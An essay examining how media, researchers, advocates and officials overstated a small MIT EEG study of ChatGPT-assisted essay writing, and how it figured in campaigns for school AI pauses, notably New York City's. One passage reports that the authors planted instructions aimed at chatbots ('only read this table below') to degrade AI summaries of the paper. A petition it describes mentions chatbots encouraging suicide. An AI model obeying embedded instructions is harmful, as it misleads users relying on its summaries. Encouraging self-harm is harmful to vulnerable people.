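Chow (2025) reported the study in Time magazine on 17 June, a week after its release, under the title *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*. Nataliya Kosmyna, the study's lead author, told Chow that she had not waited for peer review, which can take eight months or more, because she was afraid that within six to eight months some policymaker would decide "let's do GPT kindergarten". She thought that would be "absolutely bad and detrimental", and added, "Developing brains are at the highest risk."

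Nobody under 18 took part in the study, so it contains no evidence about children. Kosmyna's warning about them may still be right on other grounds, since young children have more left to learn than adults. She also told Time that people should test these tools before introducing them, which is sensible even without EEG evidence.

The article blurred the difference between her worry and her results. Chow wrote that the paper suggests language models "could actually harm learning, especially for younger users". The Hill's *ChatGPT use linked to cognitive decline* quoted the same interview and said the findings suggest harm to "cognitive function over time, especially in younger users". It thus presented a researcher's fear about kindergartens as a finding, although the experiment was on adults.

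Some of Kosmyna's other remarks went further than her data. She said of people who had relied on ChatGPT that "you basically didn't integrate any of it into your memory networks", but 12 of the 18 ChatGPT users correctly quoted a sentence from their third essay, so they had stored some of it. She also said of her next study, on programmers, that "the results are even worse". Eight days later, in the Nature news report that Scientific American reprinted, she said that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. If so, lower connectivity alone cannot make a result "worse". Her team does not seem to have published the programming results that would show what she meant.

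### Headlines and the evidence they lacked

The MIT team asked participants about their essays and marked what they wrote, but did not otherwise test their abilities. By using "cognitive decline" in its headline, The Hill therefore assumed that participants had lost an ability and that the loss would last.

KTNV's *Study warns ChatGPT may be harming our brains*, a Scripps News report, linked "frequent use" of language models to "measurable cognitive decline". Computing's *ChatGPT is making you dumber* stated in a picture caption that the study "proved" that "prolonged use" affects brain connectivity. The ChatGPT group wrote with the chatbot for one hour in total, in three 20-minute essays spread over as much as four months, which is hard to call frequent or prolonged use.

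Computing opened its article by claiming that people who "regularly use chatbots" have lower brain activity than people who rely on their own thoughts. The MIT team assigned participants to groups at random rather than comparing regular users with others, so someone who used ChatGPT every day at home could have ended up in the group without tools. Computing presented a difference measured during a task as a trait of a kind of person, much as the phrase "lazy thinkers" does. 80 Level, a site for video-game developers, claimed in a headline that ChatGPT "actually makes you dumber".

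Claims about critical thinking became firmer as they spread. Time wrote in its headline that ChatGPT "may be eroding" critical thinking. A week later, TechNewsWorld ran the headline *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025), and Science Chronicle (2025) reported that people who relied on ChatGPT "displayed diminished critical thinking skills". The study did not test critical thinking, so it supports none of these versions. The idea may have come from the team's definition of cognitive debt, which includes less critical inquiry among the long-term costs.

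Some phrases overstated the EEG signal itself:

- MIT News relayed a TechCrunch story in which ChatGPT users "showed minimal brain engagement". The paper ranks them lowest of three groups, and the lowest of three values need not be small.
- Time reported "weaker alpha and theta brain waves" in people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided. The team measured connectivity and left out the strength of the rhythms, so the paper does not show whether any waves were weaker.
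- Time also quoted a psychiatrist, Zishan Khan, who warned that "neural connections" used for memory and resilience would weaken in young people who rely on AI. Khan was speaking from clinical experience. In an article about brain connectivity, though, readers could easily take this to mean that the EEG had detected physical connections wasting away.

TheBlaze's *MIT studied the effects of using AI on the human brain* called the effects "devastating", and LADbible titled its article *First ever study on people’s brains after using ChatGPT produces horrifying results*. The numbers in the paper do not seem to justify either "devastating" or "horrifying".

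A handful of headlines cannot show how common such overreading was. To measure that, someone would have to draw a sample from all the coverage and compare each claim with the paper.

### Where "47 percent" came from

The most repeated figure is a 47 percent reduction in brain connectivity. TheBlaze credited it to Alex Vacca, a technology writer who posted about the study on X. According to that article, Vacca noted that connections had dropped from 79 to 42 and wrote, "That's a 47% reduction in brain connectivity." The arithmetic is correct, since 42 is 46.8 percent less than 79. The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, an early critique of the study, mentions a thread, probably Vacca's, that made the same claim and had about 17 million impressions in 24 hours. Peter Smith, on the website AIGazine, later gave the 47 percent figure without saying where it came from.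 It probably also comes from the drop from 79 to 42.

But the 79 and the 42 are counts of electrode pairs at which one group had reliably higher connectivity than the other, not amounts of connectivity. If two school classes took the same 1,024-question test, class A might do reliably better on 79 questions and class B on 42, with no reliable difference on the other 903. Those counts would not show that class B knows 47 percent less.

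The table applies Vacca's method to all four frequency bands. The last column compares the summed connectivity values instead.

| Band | Pairs higher without tools | Pairs higher with ChatGPT | ChatGPT group by Vacca's method | ChatGPT group by summed connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 78 | 31 | 60% lower | 35% lower |
| Theta | 65 | 29 | 55% lower | 19% lower |
| Alpha | 79 | 42 | 47% lower | 19% lower |
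| Beta | 49 | 58 | 18% higher | 9% lower |

Applying the method to the beta band would give an 18 percent increase in brain connectivity with ChatGPT. The sums are closer to what people think the 47 percent means, but they probably exaggerate the gap too, because they leave out all the pairs where the groups did not differ.

Science Chronicle used the paper's own figure, "up to 55% lower" in low-frequency networks. It is unclear how the MIT team calculated this figure, because it matches both the fall in theta counts, from 65 to 29, and the gap in summed delta connectivity between the unaided writers and the *search* group. If the figure came from the counts, the team made the same mistake as Vacca.

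Smith also reported "an 83% memory recall drop", misstating the share of ChatGPT users who had trouble quoting from their first essay as the amount of memory they lost. TheBlaze reported the figure correctly. Smith left out that the gap mostly closed in later sessions.

### The team's word list and its own wording

In their FAQ, Kosmyna and Hauptmann answer "No!" to the question of whether language models make us "dumber". They ask people, especially journalists, not to use "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm", "damage", "passivity" or "trimming", because the paper did not use these words. A second list adds "terrifying findings", "impact negatively" and "LLMs make you stop thinking".

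The MIT team's request that journalists avoid certain words is fair for words like "dumber" and "brain damage", which the study does not support. It is less fair for "harm". The team's own definition of cognitive debt includes long-term costs, and a journalist who calls those costs harms has not distorted much. The team doesn't apply its list strictly either. On the project's website, Kosmyna and colleagues list Time among the outlets that avoided sensationalist claims, although Chow wrote in Time that language models could "harm learning".

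The wording of the paper's abstract also contributed to some of the coverage. The abstract reported "robust evidence" that the three groups had different connectivity patterns, a strong phrase for groups of 18 and an unclear correction for about a thousand tests. It also included the phrase "likely decrease in learning skills", though the study had not measured learning skills. The version now on the website describes the study as preliminary and calls only for exploring "any potential changes in learning skills". This is better, but the preprint had already been circulating with the stronger sentence.

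Time, The Hill and KTNV all quoted word for word from the shorter abstract on the preprint's download page, where Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. "Underperformed" treats lower connectivity as worse performance, a reading Kosmyna rejected when she spoke to Nature. "Consistently" does not fit the essay marks, which were mixed, or the quoting results, which improved after the first session. The reporters quoted the sentence accurately, and the fault lies mostly with Kosmyna's team.

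The university's publicity also encouraged overreading. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* reports a "core finding" that "overreliance on AI may reduce functional brain connectivity and memory recall". But the team told participants which tool to use, so any overreliance was not their own choice.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann blame part of the noise on people who had chatbots summarise the paper. Kosmyna had expected this and told Time that she had planted "AI traps" in the text, such as an instruction to language models to "only read this table below". A chatbot that followed the instruction would give its user a poor summary, and some of those users were probably writing about the study.

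Time got one of the trap stories wrong. It originally reported that the paper never specified the version of ChatGPT, and that chatbots had made up the claim that it was GPT-4o. The BS Detector pointed out that the preprint does mention GPT-4o. Time removed the paragraph on 23 June, explaining that the mention was a typo by the authors. Two days later, Nature's report still gave GPT-4o as the model.

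### Reporters and scientists who gave the limits

Nature's news report, which Scientific American reprinted, described the study as small and warned against reading too much into it. Kosmyna told Nature's reporter that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain". Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, linked the study to a worry among creativity researchers that people who get their ideas from AI will get less practice at having their own. But he cautioned that only 18 people took part in the last session, and that they were rewriting essays on familiar topics, which may use the brain differently from writing about a new one. He also noted that connectivity rose in people who switched *to* the chatbot, the opposite of what one might expect.

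*Using ChatGPT as a homework tool?*, from the Boston public radio station WBUR, noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed and quoted Kosmyna's denial that the results meant "some brain rot or brain damage". She explained connectivity as how much different areas of the brain talk to each other, and whether they "just say 'Hi'" or talk further. The image suits a general audience, but it makes a statistical relation between electrodes sound like a conversation. Kosmyna planned to extend the research to younger students, and her warning about children needs evidence from that age group.

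The Decoder listed the study's limitations, but under the alarming headline *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*. People who saw only the headline on social media would not have known about those limitations.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in work and education, called the paper "massively misinterpreted" in a post that Marketing AI Institute quoted. He found the "consistently underperformed" sentence very misleading. In his view, the study shows that people who cheat by letting AI do their work won't learn, but not that AI makes people dumber overall. Even this slightly overstates what the study shows, since it did not test learning. Experiments like the Turkish one are better evidence for Mollick's point.

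The BS Detector asked whether anyone in the study was trying to learn, a question most coverage missed. The participants got about $100 for three sessions, already attended or worked at selective universities, and had no reason to care whether their essay writing improved. Nearly all of them were satisfied with their essays. The critique overstates the statistical problem, though. It predicts hundreds of false positives "probably even with FDR", the false-discovery-rate correction, but that correction would keep false positives to a small share of the significant results if the team applied it properly.

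Learning & the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap*, a blog post for teachers, describes colleagues who normally distrust weak studies but championed this one as the final word on AI in education. According to the post, they did so because the study confirmed what many people already believed and because it involved neuroscience. The National Education Policy Center's *Code Acts in Education* presents the episode as part of a wider fascination, in science as well as the media, with locating learning in the brain.

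Pirate Wires argued that people who believe a chatbot has damaged their brains could be harmed by that belief, because they would expect less of themselves and adapt less well. This is plausible, and WBUR reports that Kosmyna received thousands of emails, some from concerned and confused students, but the argument is still a guess about how readers react.

### Citations in research papers

Researchers have more time than reporters and usually link to the original, but some of them have restated the study just as loosely.

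The clearest case is a July 2026 preprint about a writing tool that asks students questions instead of writing for them. Bi, Wei and Zhou (2026) write in *Prober.ai* that the drop in connectivity persisted "even when participants were instructed to use the AI as a 'thinking partner'". The MIT study had only one ChatGPT group and no such condition. Bi and colleagues conclude that "the mere availability of generated text suppresses independent reasoning", and use this to justify a tool that does not generate text.

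If the condition had existed, its result would be among the most important in the debate, because it would mean that telling students to use AI thoughtfully does not help. The limited evidence available points the other way. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the assistant only conceptual questions scored about as well as those without AI, although they chose that approach rather than being assigned it. A tool that makes students defend their arguments may well be a good idea, but Bi and colleagues would need to test it on students.

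They also report significantly lower alpha connectivity with ChatGPT than with a search engine. This finding is shaky, because even without a correction for multiple tests, the two groups differed at no more alpha pairs than chance would produce.

Other papers misstate the study in smaller ways. *PAUSE* correctly labels it a preprint with 54 participants, but then describes weaker connectivity across "memory, attention, and executive networks". The MIT team recorded signals at 32 places on the scalp, and calling the links between them a memory network presents a reverse inference as part of the data. Oertel and colleagues give the right sample sizes, but attribute the lower engagement in unaided writing to all 18 people in the last session, when only nine of them were writing unaided.

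The term "cognitive debt" has changed meaning in later papers. *PAUSE* uses it for the reduced brain engagement itself, while the MIT team had long-term harms in mind. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on software developers, defines it as "the measurable erosion of recall, comprehension, and ownership" that builds up when AI does someone's work. The paper treats this erosion as "demonstrated experimentally" in AI-assisted writing, presumably by the MIT team. But that team reported no measure of comprehension, and more ChatGPT users quoted correctly and claimed full ownership in the third session than in the first.

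Oertel and colleagues list other uses of "cognitive debt," including Storey's, which describes a team that no longer shares an understanding of its own software. Papers on "cognitive debt" cover quite different things, so they can't all be counted as confirming the MIT result.

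## How the findings entered school policy and law

Campaigners for AI-free classrooms cited the loosest press accounts of the MIT study in petitions and position statements, and some lawmakers then cited the petitions. School officials have been more careful, or at least quieter. New York City adopted what it calls the broadest pause in the United States, but has never mentioned the study in its public explanations of that pause.

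### The coalition's footnotes

According to Fairplay's press release, *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organizations and 142 individuals signed the April 2026 statement calling for a five-year pause. The statement divides its claims into "What we know" and "What we don't know". Fairplay cites the MIT preprint under "What we know", to support the claim that AI products "encourage cognitive offloading and impede effortful processing" and also impede reasoning, creativity, critical thinking, mastery of reading and writing, and other skills that children need.

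The preprint appears only in a footnote to that sentence. Someone who reads just the main text would not learn that the evidence includes an EEG experiment or that its participants were adults.

The sentence has four footnotes. One cites a journal article by Jose and colleagues on whether AI in education enhances or erodes thinking. Another cites both a newsletter by the linguist Emily Bender and a test of how well AI search engines credit news articles. The other two cite the preprint of the MIT experiment and an article about it by Nicolas Hulscher, headed "MIT Study Finds Artificial Intelligence Use Reprograms the Brain, Leading to Cognitive Decline". The preprint has no evidence of a lasting change or a lost ability, so Hulscher's article adds a stronger claim but no new data.

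The MIT study supports the coalition's sentence only if weaker connectivity meant less thinking, less thinking during three essays meant less learning, the loss lasts, and the same happens in children. The study comes closest to supporting the sentence on creativity, because two teachers gave the ChatGPT essays lower marks for uniqueness.

The statement is also inconsistent about how much is known. Under "What we know", it says that generative AI "undermines and erodes cognitive development". Under "What we don't know", it says that the long-term effects on cognitive development "are a mystery". The two claims would be compatible if the first meant only short-term effects on schoolwork, but development is a long-term process, and most readers will take the word that way.

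The coalition also overread better evidence, which came from test scores rather than brain recordings. It claims that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests than students without them, even when the chatbot is programmed not to give answers. One of its two sources is a Popular Science article about the Turkish experiment. In that experiment, pupils whose chatbot gave answers did do worse, but those whose chatbot withheld them did about as well as pupils who used books. The coalition could soundly have claimed that pupils who get answers from a chatbot learn less.

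Jared Cooney Horvath, who signed as a neuroscientist, goes further in the press release, saying that nearly every study of AI in schools from kindergarten to twelfth grade "reports something bad", including less learning and less creativity. The Turkish result for the chatbot that withheld answers is at least one important exception, and very few studies have tested young children.

Fairplay also wrote a policy that school districts can adopt, the *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026). Its one-paragraph summary mentions risks to academic integrity, privacy, cognitive skills and mental health, but the rules contain no findings about the brain or anything else. A district that adopted it would have three months to stop using the products with pupils. It could make exceptions for disabilities and for lessons that cannot meet their goal without AI. The policy does not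 cover pupils' unsanctioned use of AI, which a district has to handle elsewhere, so it would not affect the kind of homework use that the Chinese study examined.

### The argument from the developing brain

On the day the coalition published its statement, Gioino (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Doctors and education experts who studied AI's impact on the young* that the experts' "core finding" was that AI interferes with children's development. Gioino explained that the brain is not fully formed until the mid-twenties, and that the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and reasoning, is among the last regions to mature.

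The coalition's statement contains no such finding and mentions neither the prefrontal cortex nor the age. The closest passage is a privacy warning about marketing that "exploits immature brain development". Emily Cherkin, a co-author whom Gioino interviewed, may have raised the point in conversation. Gioino also described the MIT preprint as "a joint MIT and Harvard study" that found AI use impairs independent thinking over time. The preprint lists no Harvard author, though some participants studied there. The statement cites the preprint in a footnote, but Gioino presented it as one of the statement's main findings.

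The claim about the prefrontal cortex is broadly true. Imaging studies that follow young people show its outer layer thinning and its fibres gaining insulation through adolescence and into the twenties. But these changes are gradual, and no study shows that the brain finishes maturing at 25. More importantly, evidence that a region is still maturing does not show how a chatbot affects it. The argument needs another premise, such as that using AI in these years alters how the region matures, or that children who miss certain practice then cannot make it up later. Neither the MIT study nor any other brain study of AI use has so far tested such a premise.

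Without the extra premise, the argument is too broad. It would apply equally to calculators, television and the answers at the back of a textbook, and it would extend the pause to most university students. The MIT participants, whose average age was 22.9, were still inside the supposed window. If anything, this makes their results slightly more relevant to a 17-year-old than critics allow, but not to a child learning to read.

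Cherkin made a better argument in the same article. Adults who use AI hand over skills they already have, she said, whereas children may never build them, and "if they're never building skills, they have none to offload". This is a claim about learning, and researchers can test it by giving children of different ages the same help and then taking it away. The Chinese records partly support her claim, since the losses were larger in lower secondary school than in upper secondary. The American tutoring records support it less, because fifth-graders did not speed up on problems that a chatbot can easily solve.

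Age limits can also be based on what children can do at a given age, without any neuroscience. The fact that the brain matures until the mid-twenties does not explain why a rule should stop at eighth grade. The Manhattan Institute's *One Size Does Not Fit All* argues that no state's guidance is organized around children's development, and that states have asked how AI belongs in classrooms before asking at what age pupils should use it. That criticism seems fair, and school psychology can help a great deal in deciding the right age.

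### New York City from guidance to pause

The New York campaign used brain evidence from early on. By December 2025, the blog NYC Public School Parents (2025) said there was "increasing evidence that AI use in educational contexts rewires your brain" and that an MIT team had found a significant decrease in brain activity among students who wrote essays with AI. The same two sentences appear in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, a petition by Leonie Haimson, co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy.

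Both sentences misdescribe the experiment, which measured connectivity, not the strength of brain activity. "Decrease" suggests that the same people's readings fell when they started using AI, but the main result compares different groups. "Rewires" implies a physical change, which EEG connectivity does not show. Still, these are two sentences in a long petition, in which Haimson and the other signatories also object to the collection of children's voice recordings, bias, chatbots that have encouraged suicide, the cost of contracts, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

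The city's first official text came on 24 March 2026, when New York City Public Schools (2026) described guidance on academic integrity, student privacy and data security, and stressed that people must judge what AI produces. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels called AI "a powerful tool" that could give teachers more time. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* that the guidance gave grading a red light, research a yellow one and translation a green one.

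The New York City Department of Education's guidance did not yet cover the worry for which campaigners cite the MIT study, that pupils will let AI think for them. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026) noted that the department listed "cognitive offloading" among topics "under development", to follow within three months. Parents' groups attacked the omission. Their summary, Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026), urged people to ask for a two-year moratorium to protect children's privacy, cognitive development, creativity and mental health, as well as the environment.

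On 9 June, 29 of the City Council's 51 members wrote to the mayor and the chancellor. Their letter, which the advocacy group Class Size Matters (2026) published, asked for an immediate pause and did not mention the MIT study or brain recordings. The members relied on the parents' petition, Fairplay's statement, a report by the Brookings Institution think tank, and a state audit that found the city's privacy practices did not comply with state law. They also complained that the department had consulted mostly its own administrators and industry representatives before posting the guidance.

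The petition and Fairplay's statement nevertheless both cite the MIT study, an experiment with 54 adults, and it is the only brain research they draw on. Class Size Matters and the Alliance for Quality Education signed both documents, as did the law professor Zephyr Teachout and Kelly Clancy, one of the statement's five authors. A council member could reasonably see the two documents as separate bodies of concern, despite the shared evidence and signatories.

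The MIT team's ideas may have reached the council by a third route, through Brookings. The council members quoted its conclusion that "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits". Brookings reached this conclusion after consulting more than 500 people in 50 countries and reviewing over 400 studies. Fortune (2026) reported that Brookings describes what "researchers call 'cognitive debt' or 'atrophy'", in which users put off mental effort by relying repeatedly on outside systems. That is almost word for word the MIT team's definition. GBH (2026), the Boston public broadcaster, carried a report that likened the decline to one "more commonly associated with aging brains". The comparison is misleading for children because ageing takes away abilities that people already have, and pupils who skip the work never gain those abilities in the first place.

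Brookings Institution's *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI* (2026) refers to "potential" risks on the current path, argues that it is not too late to change course, and offers steps for schools, companies, governments and families rather than calling for a ban. The Council letter includes the phrase about the current path but omits the steps for using AI well. An opinion article in City & State (2026) then described the letter as supporting a two-year moratorium. The letter mentions that parents want two years, but it asks for a pause until the city has developed rigorous safeguards.

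Later that month, at a Council hearing on technology in schools, council member Eric Dinowitz introduced two measures. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium* (2026), one would require annual reports on which AI tools the schools have approved, and the other would require quarterly reports on data breaches. Both would be worthwhile regardless of how AI affects learning or the brain.

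#### The reasons the city gave

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels announced the pause on 2 September 2026. For one school year, pupils in the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade may not use generative AI in class, with exceptions mainly for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. The rule covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrollment. High schools may apply for one of five pilots, which together can include at most 50,000 students. All high school students take two 45-minute lessons about AI. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade.

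The city gave its reasons in an announcement, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026); the transcript of the launch, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026); and a page for families, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools). The table lists them with the earlier New York documents.

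| Document | Reasons about thinking and learning | Privacy | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition by Haimson | AI weakens cognitive skills and "rewires your brain" | Yes | Cited |
| March release by New York City Public Schools | Academic integrity, human judgment | Yes | Absent |
| Council letter, published by Class Size Matters | Risks to learning, basic skills and cognitive development | Yes | Absent, but in two linked documents |
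| September announcement by the New York City Mayor's Office | Children need teachers, peers and hard problems | For the pilots | Absent |
| September press conference, New York City Mayor's Office | The same, plus no independent evidence of benefit | Yes | Absent |
| Page for families, New York City Public Schools | AI can let pupils bypass thinking and can displace hands-on learning | Yes | Absent |

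Officials came closest to a brain claim when Mamdani asked how to protect children's "developing minds". He explained the age limit by comparing it to cooking, saying that a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove but a 16-year-old can learn to. Samuels spoke of "productive struggle", the idea that pupils learn by getting a hard problem wrong and trying again. Rita Joseph, a council member, praised the city for listening to parents who had signed petitions, and the chancellor's page credits a public consultation in the spring. The page links to Brookings and to a policy statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics as further reading.

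Mamdani's main empirical claim was that he had "yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school pupils, except research that companies had paid for. As a claim about who has to prove what, this is reasonable, because good experiments with young children barely exist. But it is a little one-sided, since hardly any experiments show harm at those ages either. Company ties are also an unreliable guide to a study's findings. Company researchers produced both the tutoring-software study and the experiment on programmers, and both reported harm to learning.

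None of these official reasons overstates the MIT study's findings. The documents don't show whether the petition's claims about the brain added to the pressure that led to the pause. Parents had many other complaints. Lincoln Restler, a council member, said at the launch that he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program.

Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI at about the same time. Some school board members learned of it in a committee meeting. Education Week (2026) reported that one of them, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the "de facto moratorium" but said it "didn't really come from the board". The restriction may well be sensible, but without a board resolution giving the reasons for it, parents would find it harder to check than New York's, which the mayor had to defend in front of reporters. Klein (2026) noted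 in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the country's two largest districts were now limiting pupils' use of AI.

### Bills and testimony

State legislators were already working on AI in schools before these pauses. The Center for Democracy and Technology counted more than 50 bills in 21 states during 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *States Put 'Unprecedented' Attention on AI's Role in Schools*). Many legislators describe the problem in terms of thinking and development. Virginia state delegate Sam Rasoul said that AI tools had advanced faster than education, and that the gap "is limiting students' cognitive development, particularly in high school" (Virginia Mercury, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers propose guardrails for artificial intelligence use in education*).

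Taken literally, Rasoul's statement is a criticism of schools for failing to keep up. But "limiting cognitive development" is a strong claim. To support it, researchers would have to follow students over time and compare those who used AI with similar students who did not. The Chinese study did this for exam results, which are only part of cognitive development.

In Congress, the MIT team's term "cognitive debt" has entered the debate over two bills. The GUARD Act would ban personalized AI chatbots for anyone under 18, and the CHATBOT Act could lead platforms to verify users' ages. R Street Institute's *Beyond the Screen* reports that supporters cite cognitive debt, the idea that AI does the hard mental work through which people learn. The report opposes both bills, so supporters might put their argument differently. If this account is accurate, the argument goes beyond the MIT study, which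 could not show that the debt exists, had no participants under 18, and used a chatbot to help people write essays. Supporters who worry about children becoming attached to chatbots would do better to cite evidence about that.

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 15 January 2026 called "Plugged Out: Examining the Impact of Technology on America's Youth". The committee listed the psychologist Jean Twenge, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky, Horvath and Cherkin as witnesses. Cherkin opened with figures on screens, including that 40 percent of two-year-olds have their own tablet (Cherkin, 2026, *Testimony of Emily B. Cherkin*). The hearing was mainly about screen time, but the committee's Democrats highlighted testimony that AI companion apps pose a greater risk to children than social media (Senate Commerce Committee, *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than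 Social Media*).

In *Written Testimony*, Horvath made the most sweeping claim about thinking. He told the senators that over two decades, children's cognitive development had stalled in much of the developed world and in many areas reversed, with falling literacy, numeracy and attention. He pointed to the spread of digital technology in classrooms as the major change that sets today's schools apart. Although Horvath is a neuroscientist, his opening argument relies on measured skills, which are a better guide to learning than brain data. But it does not show that classroom devices caused the decline, because many other things changed in children's lives over those 20 years, including phones at home and a pandemic. The decline is also poor evidence about chatbots, because most of those two decades had passed before ChatGPT came out.

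Retellings of the findings added claims about brain damage. EducationHQ, an Australian education news site, reported that Horvath had warned that more classroom technology could "compound the damage already done to children's brains", but the passage it then quoted is about literacy, numeracy, attention and reasoning. A drop in test scores is serious, but describing it as an injury matters for policy because schools can reteach fractions, whereas nobody has a remedy for damaged brains.

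The same few people recur in these documents. Horvath's *Written Testimony* (2026), given to a Vermont House committee on bill H.650, has the same opening. He then signed Fairplay's statement, as did Angela Arsenault, a member of the Vermont House. Cherkin testified in January and co-wrote the statement in April. This is not improper, since experts naturally repeat the views they hold. But a legislator who meets the same argument in a hearing, a letter and a position statement should check how many studies are behind it.

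Legislators also hear from people who want AI in schools under better rules. At a Senate education subcommittee hearing in June 2026, witnesses asked for guardrails and for teacher training, which they considered critical because the technology is changing so fast (Vilcarino, 2026, *At U.S. Senate Hearing, a Call for AI That Protects 'Human Judgment'*). One witness, Mote (2026, *Written testimony*), runs a nonprofit that promotes innovation in education.

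### Brain scans in British early-years policy

Britain had a similar argument fifteen years earlier, long enough ago to see how it turned out. In January 2011 the Labour politician Graham Allen published *Early Intervention: The Next Steps*, a report for the government on helping children early, especially in their first three years. Its cover showed scans of two three-year-olds' brains, a large one labelled "Normal" and a visibly smaller one labelled "Extreme Neglect".

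The scans came from the work of Bruce Perry, an American psychiatrist who studied severely neglected children. In *Blinded by neuroscience* (2012), David Wastell and Sue White objected that readers could not tell from the image what had happened to the child, and that policymakers were applying findings from extreme deprivation and animal experiments to ordinary poor families. In Perry's data, radiologists judged most of the scans abnormal among children raised with almost no stimulation, but only about one in ten among children whose care was chaotic and unreliable. Most of the families Allen's programmes would reach were much closer to the second group, and many were not neglecting their children at all.

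Wastell and White thought the brain science made a political choice look like a technical one, though they did not argue that helping young families was a bad idea. If scans prove that the first three years are decisive, questions about how far the state should intervene in families, or whether poor parents need money more than parenting courses, start to look like a waste of time. The appeal to critical years also implies that help comes too late for older children.

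One of the programmes Allen favoured was the Family Nurse Partnership, which sends nurses to visit young first-time mothers. American trials had already reported benefits, so the case for it never depended on the scan. British researchers then tested it with more than 1,600 teenage mothers and reported in 2015 that the visits had improved none of the trial's four main outcomes, which included smoking in pregnancy and birth weight. A later follow-up found somewhat better development among the children when they started school. Officials learned of these results by comparing families who received the visits with families who did not, and even an accurate picture of a neglected child's brain could not have predicted them.

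The brain evidence is weaker in the AI debate. Perry scanned young children who had suffered the condition that Allen wanted to prevent, while the MIT team recorded adults during a task that six-year-olds don't do. But Allen's scan was on the cover of a report to the government, whereas the MIT study appears in a footnote and a petition, and New York's officials did not rely on it. The important similarity is the effect on debate that worried Wastell and White. A parent who believes that a reading app rewires children's brains will not be very interested in whether the app teaches reading.

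### A pause without proof of harm

Supporters of a pause have a good argument without the MIT study. In its statement, Fairplay calls for applying the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay protective measures when an activity might do serious damage. On this view, the companies should show that their products are safe and useful before schools adopt them.

There are several reasons to support a one-year pause on chatbots in schools. Children have to attend and cannot choose their software. Harm from slow changes in habits takes years to show up in data, and campaigners point out that schools took over a decade to ban phones. A one-year pause is also easy to reverse. Third-graders would go without chatbots, as all third-graders did before late 2022, and there is no strong evidence that they would miss anything important.

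A small calculation shows how little the brain study contributes to this argument. Suppose a school board thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a product harms pupils by an amount $H$, and a 70 percent chance that it helps them by an amount $B$. The pause is the better choice if

$$0.3\,H > 0.7\,B$$

which means that the harm would have to be more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit. A board that fears lasting gaps in reading could easily think so. Now add the MIT study, and suppose generously that its result is 1.2 times as likely if the product harms children as if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of harm rises from 30 to 34 percent, and the harm now has to be 1.9 times as large as the benefit. Only a board that was already close to the line would change its mind. A good experiment with pupils of the right age might be five times as likely to come out as it did if the product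 is harmful. That would raise the chance of harm to 68 percent, and a pause would be right even if the possible harm were only half the size of the possible benefit.

These numbers are invented, and a board may reject the approach because it will not trade one child's loss against another's gain. But someone who wants to pause because the effects are unknown doesn't need a study that reports finding them. Citing one can even weaken the case, because opponents can attack its sample and statistics and appear to have answered the argument for caution.

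#### The costs of waiting

Waiting under the precautionary principle also has drawbacks. New York said it would switch off the AI in Amira, a program that listens to children read aloud. A teacher with 25 pupils can listen to only one at a time, so if the program helped, some children will get less practice this year. R Street argues that bans on minors' use of chatbots would widen gaps in achievement. That is plausible where richer families can pay for human tutors, but it is not clear that poorer children were benefiting before. Fairplay makes the opposite prediction, that schools with less money will give their pupils AI tutors while richer schools hire people.

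A classroom pause also does not restrict home use, as a reporter pointed out to Mamdani. Samuels answered that the city would keep supporting teachers and talking with parents. Supervised use at school might teach some pupils to ask a chatbot for explanations instead of answers. If so, a pause could leave them with only the worse habits they pick up on their own. This is a guess, because nobody has good data on it for young children, but it deserves the same attention as the guesses about harm.

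Supporters seem to overlook the loss of knowledge more than any other drawback. Cherkin and Horvath both compare AI products to an untested drug that nobody would give to children. But doctors do test drugs on children, in small supervised trials with the families' consent, and that is how they find out which ones work. Fairplay's model policy calls for districts to stop piloting AI products along with everything else. In its statement, the coalition demands that products improve learning and "demonstrate absolute safety" before pupils use them. No product of any kind could meet a standard of absolute safety. If schools run no pilots, a company or a university would have to produce the evidence somewhere else, which is possible but slower.

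New York's version is better on this point because it lasts one year and includes pilots, and the mayor said the city would extend or amend the policy if the results justified it. But the city's plan for getting those results has some problems. All five pilots are in high schools, so they cannot show whether the pause was right for the 600,000 younger children it covers. Comparing those children with last year's is also difficult because officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026). The pilots are also small, and students may use one tool, Quill, for no more than 15 minutes a week, so any effect on their writing will probably be hard to detect. The advisory coalition that will recommend next steps is due to report in April 2027, before the school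 year ends.

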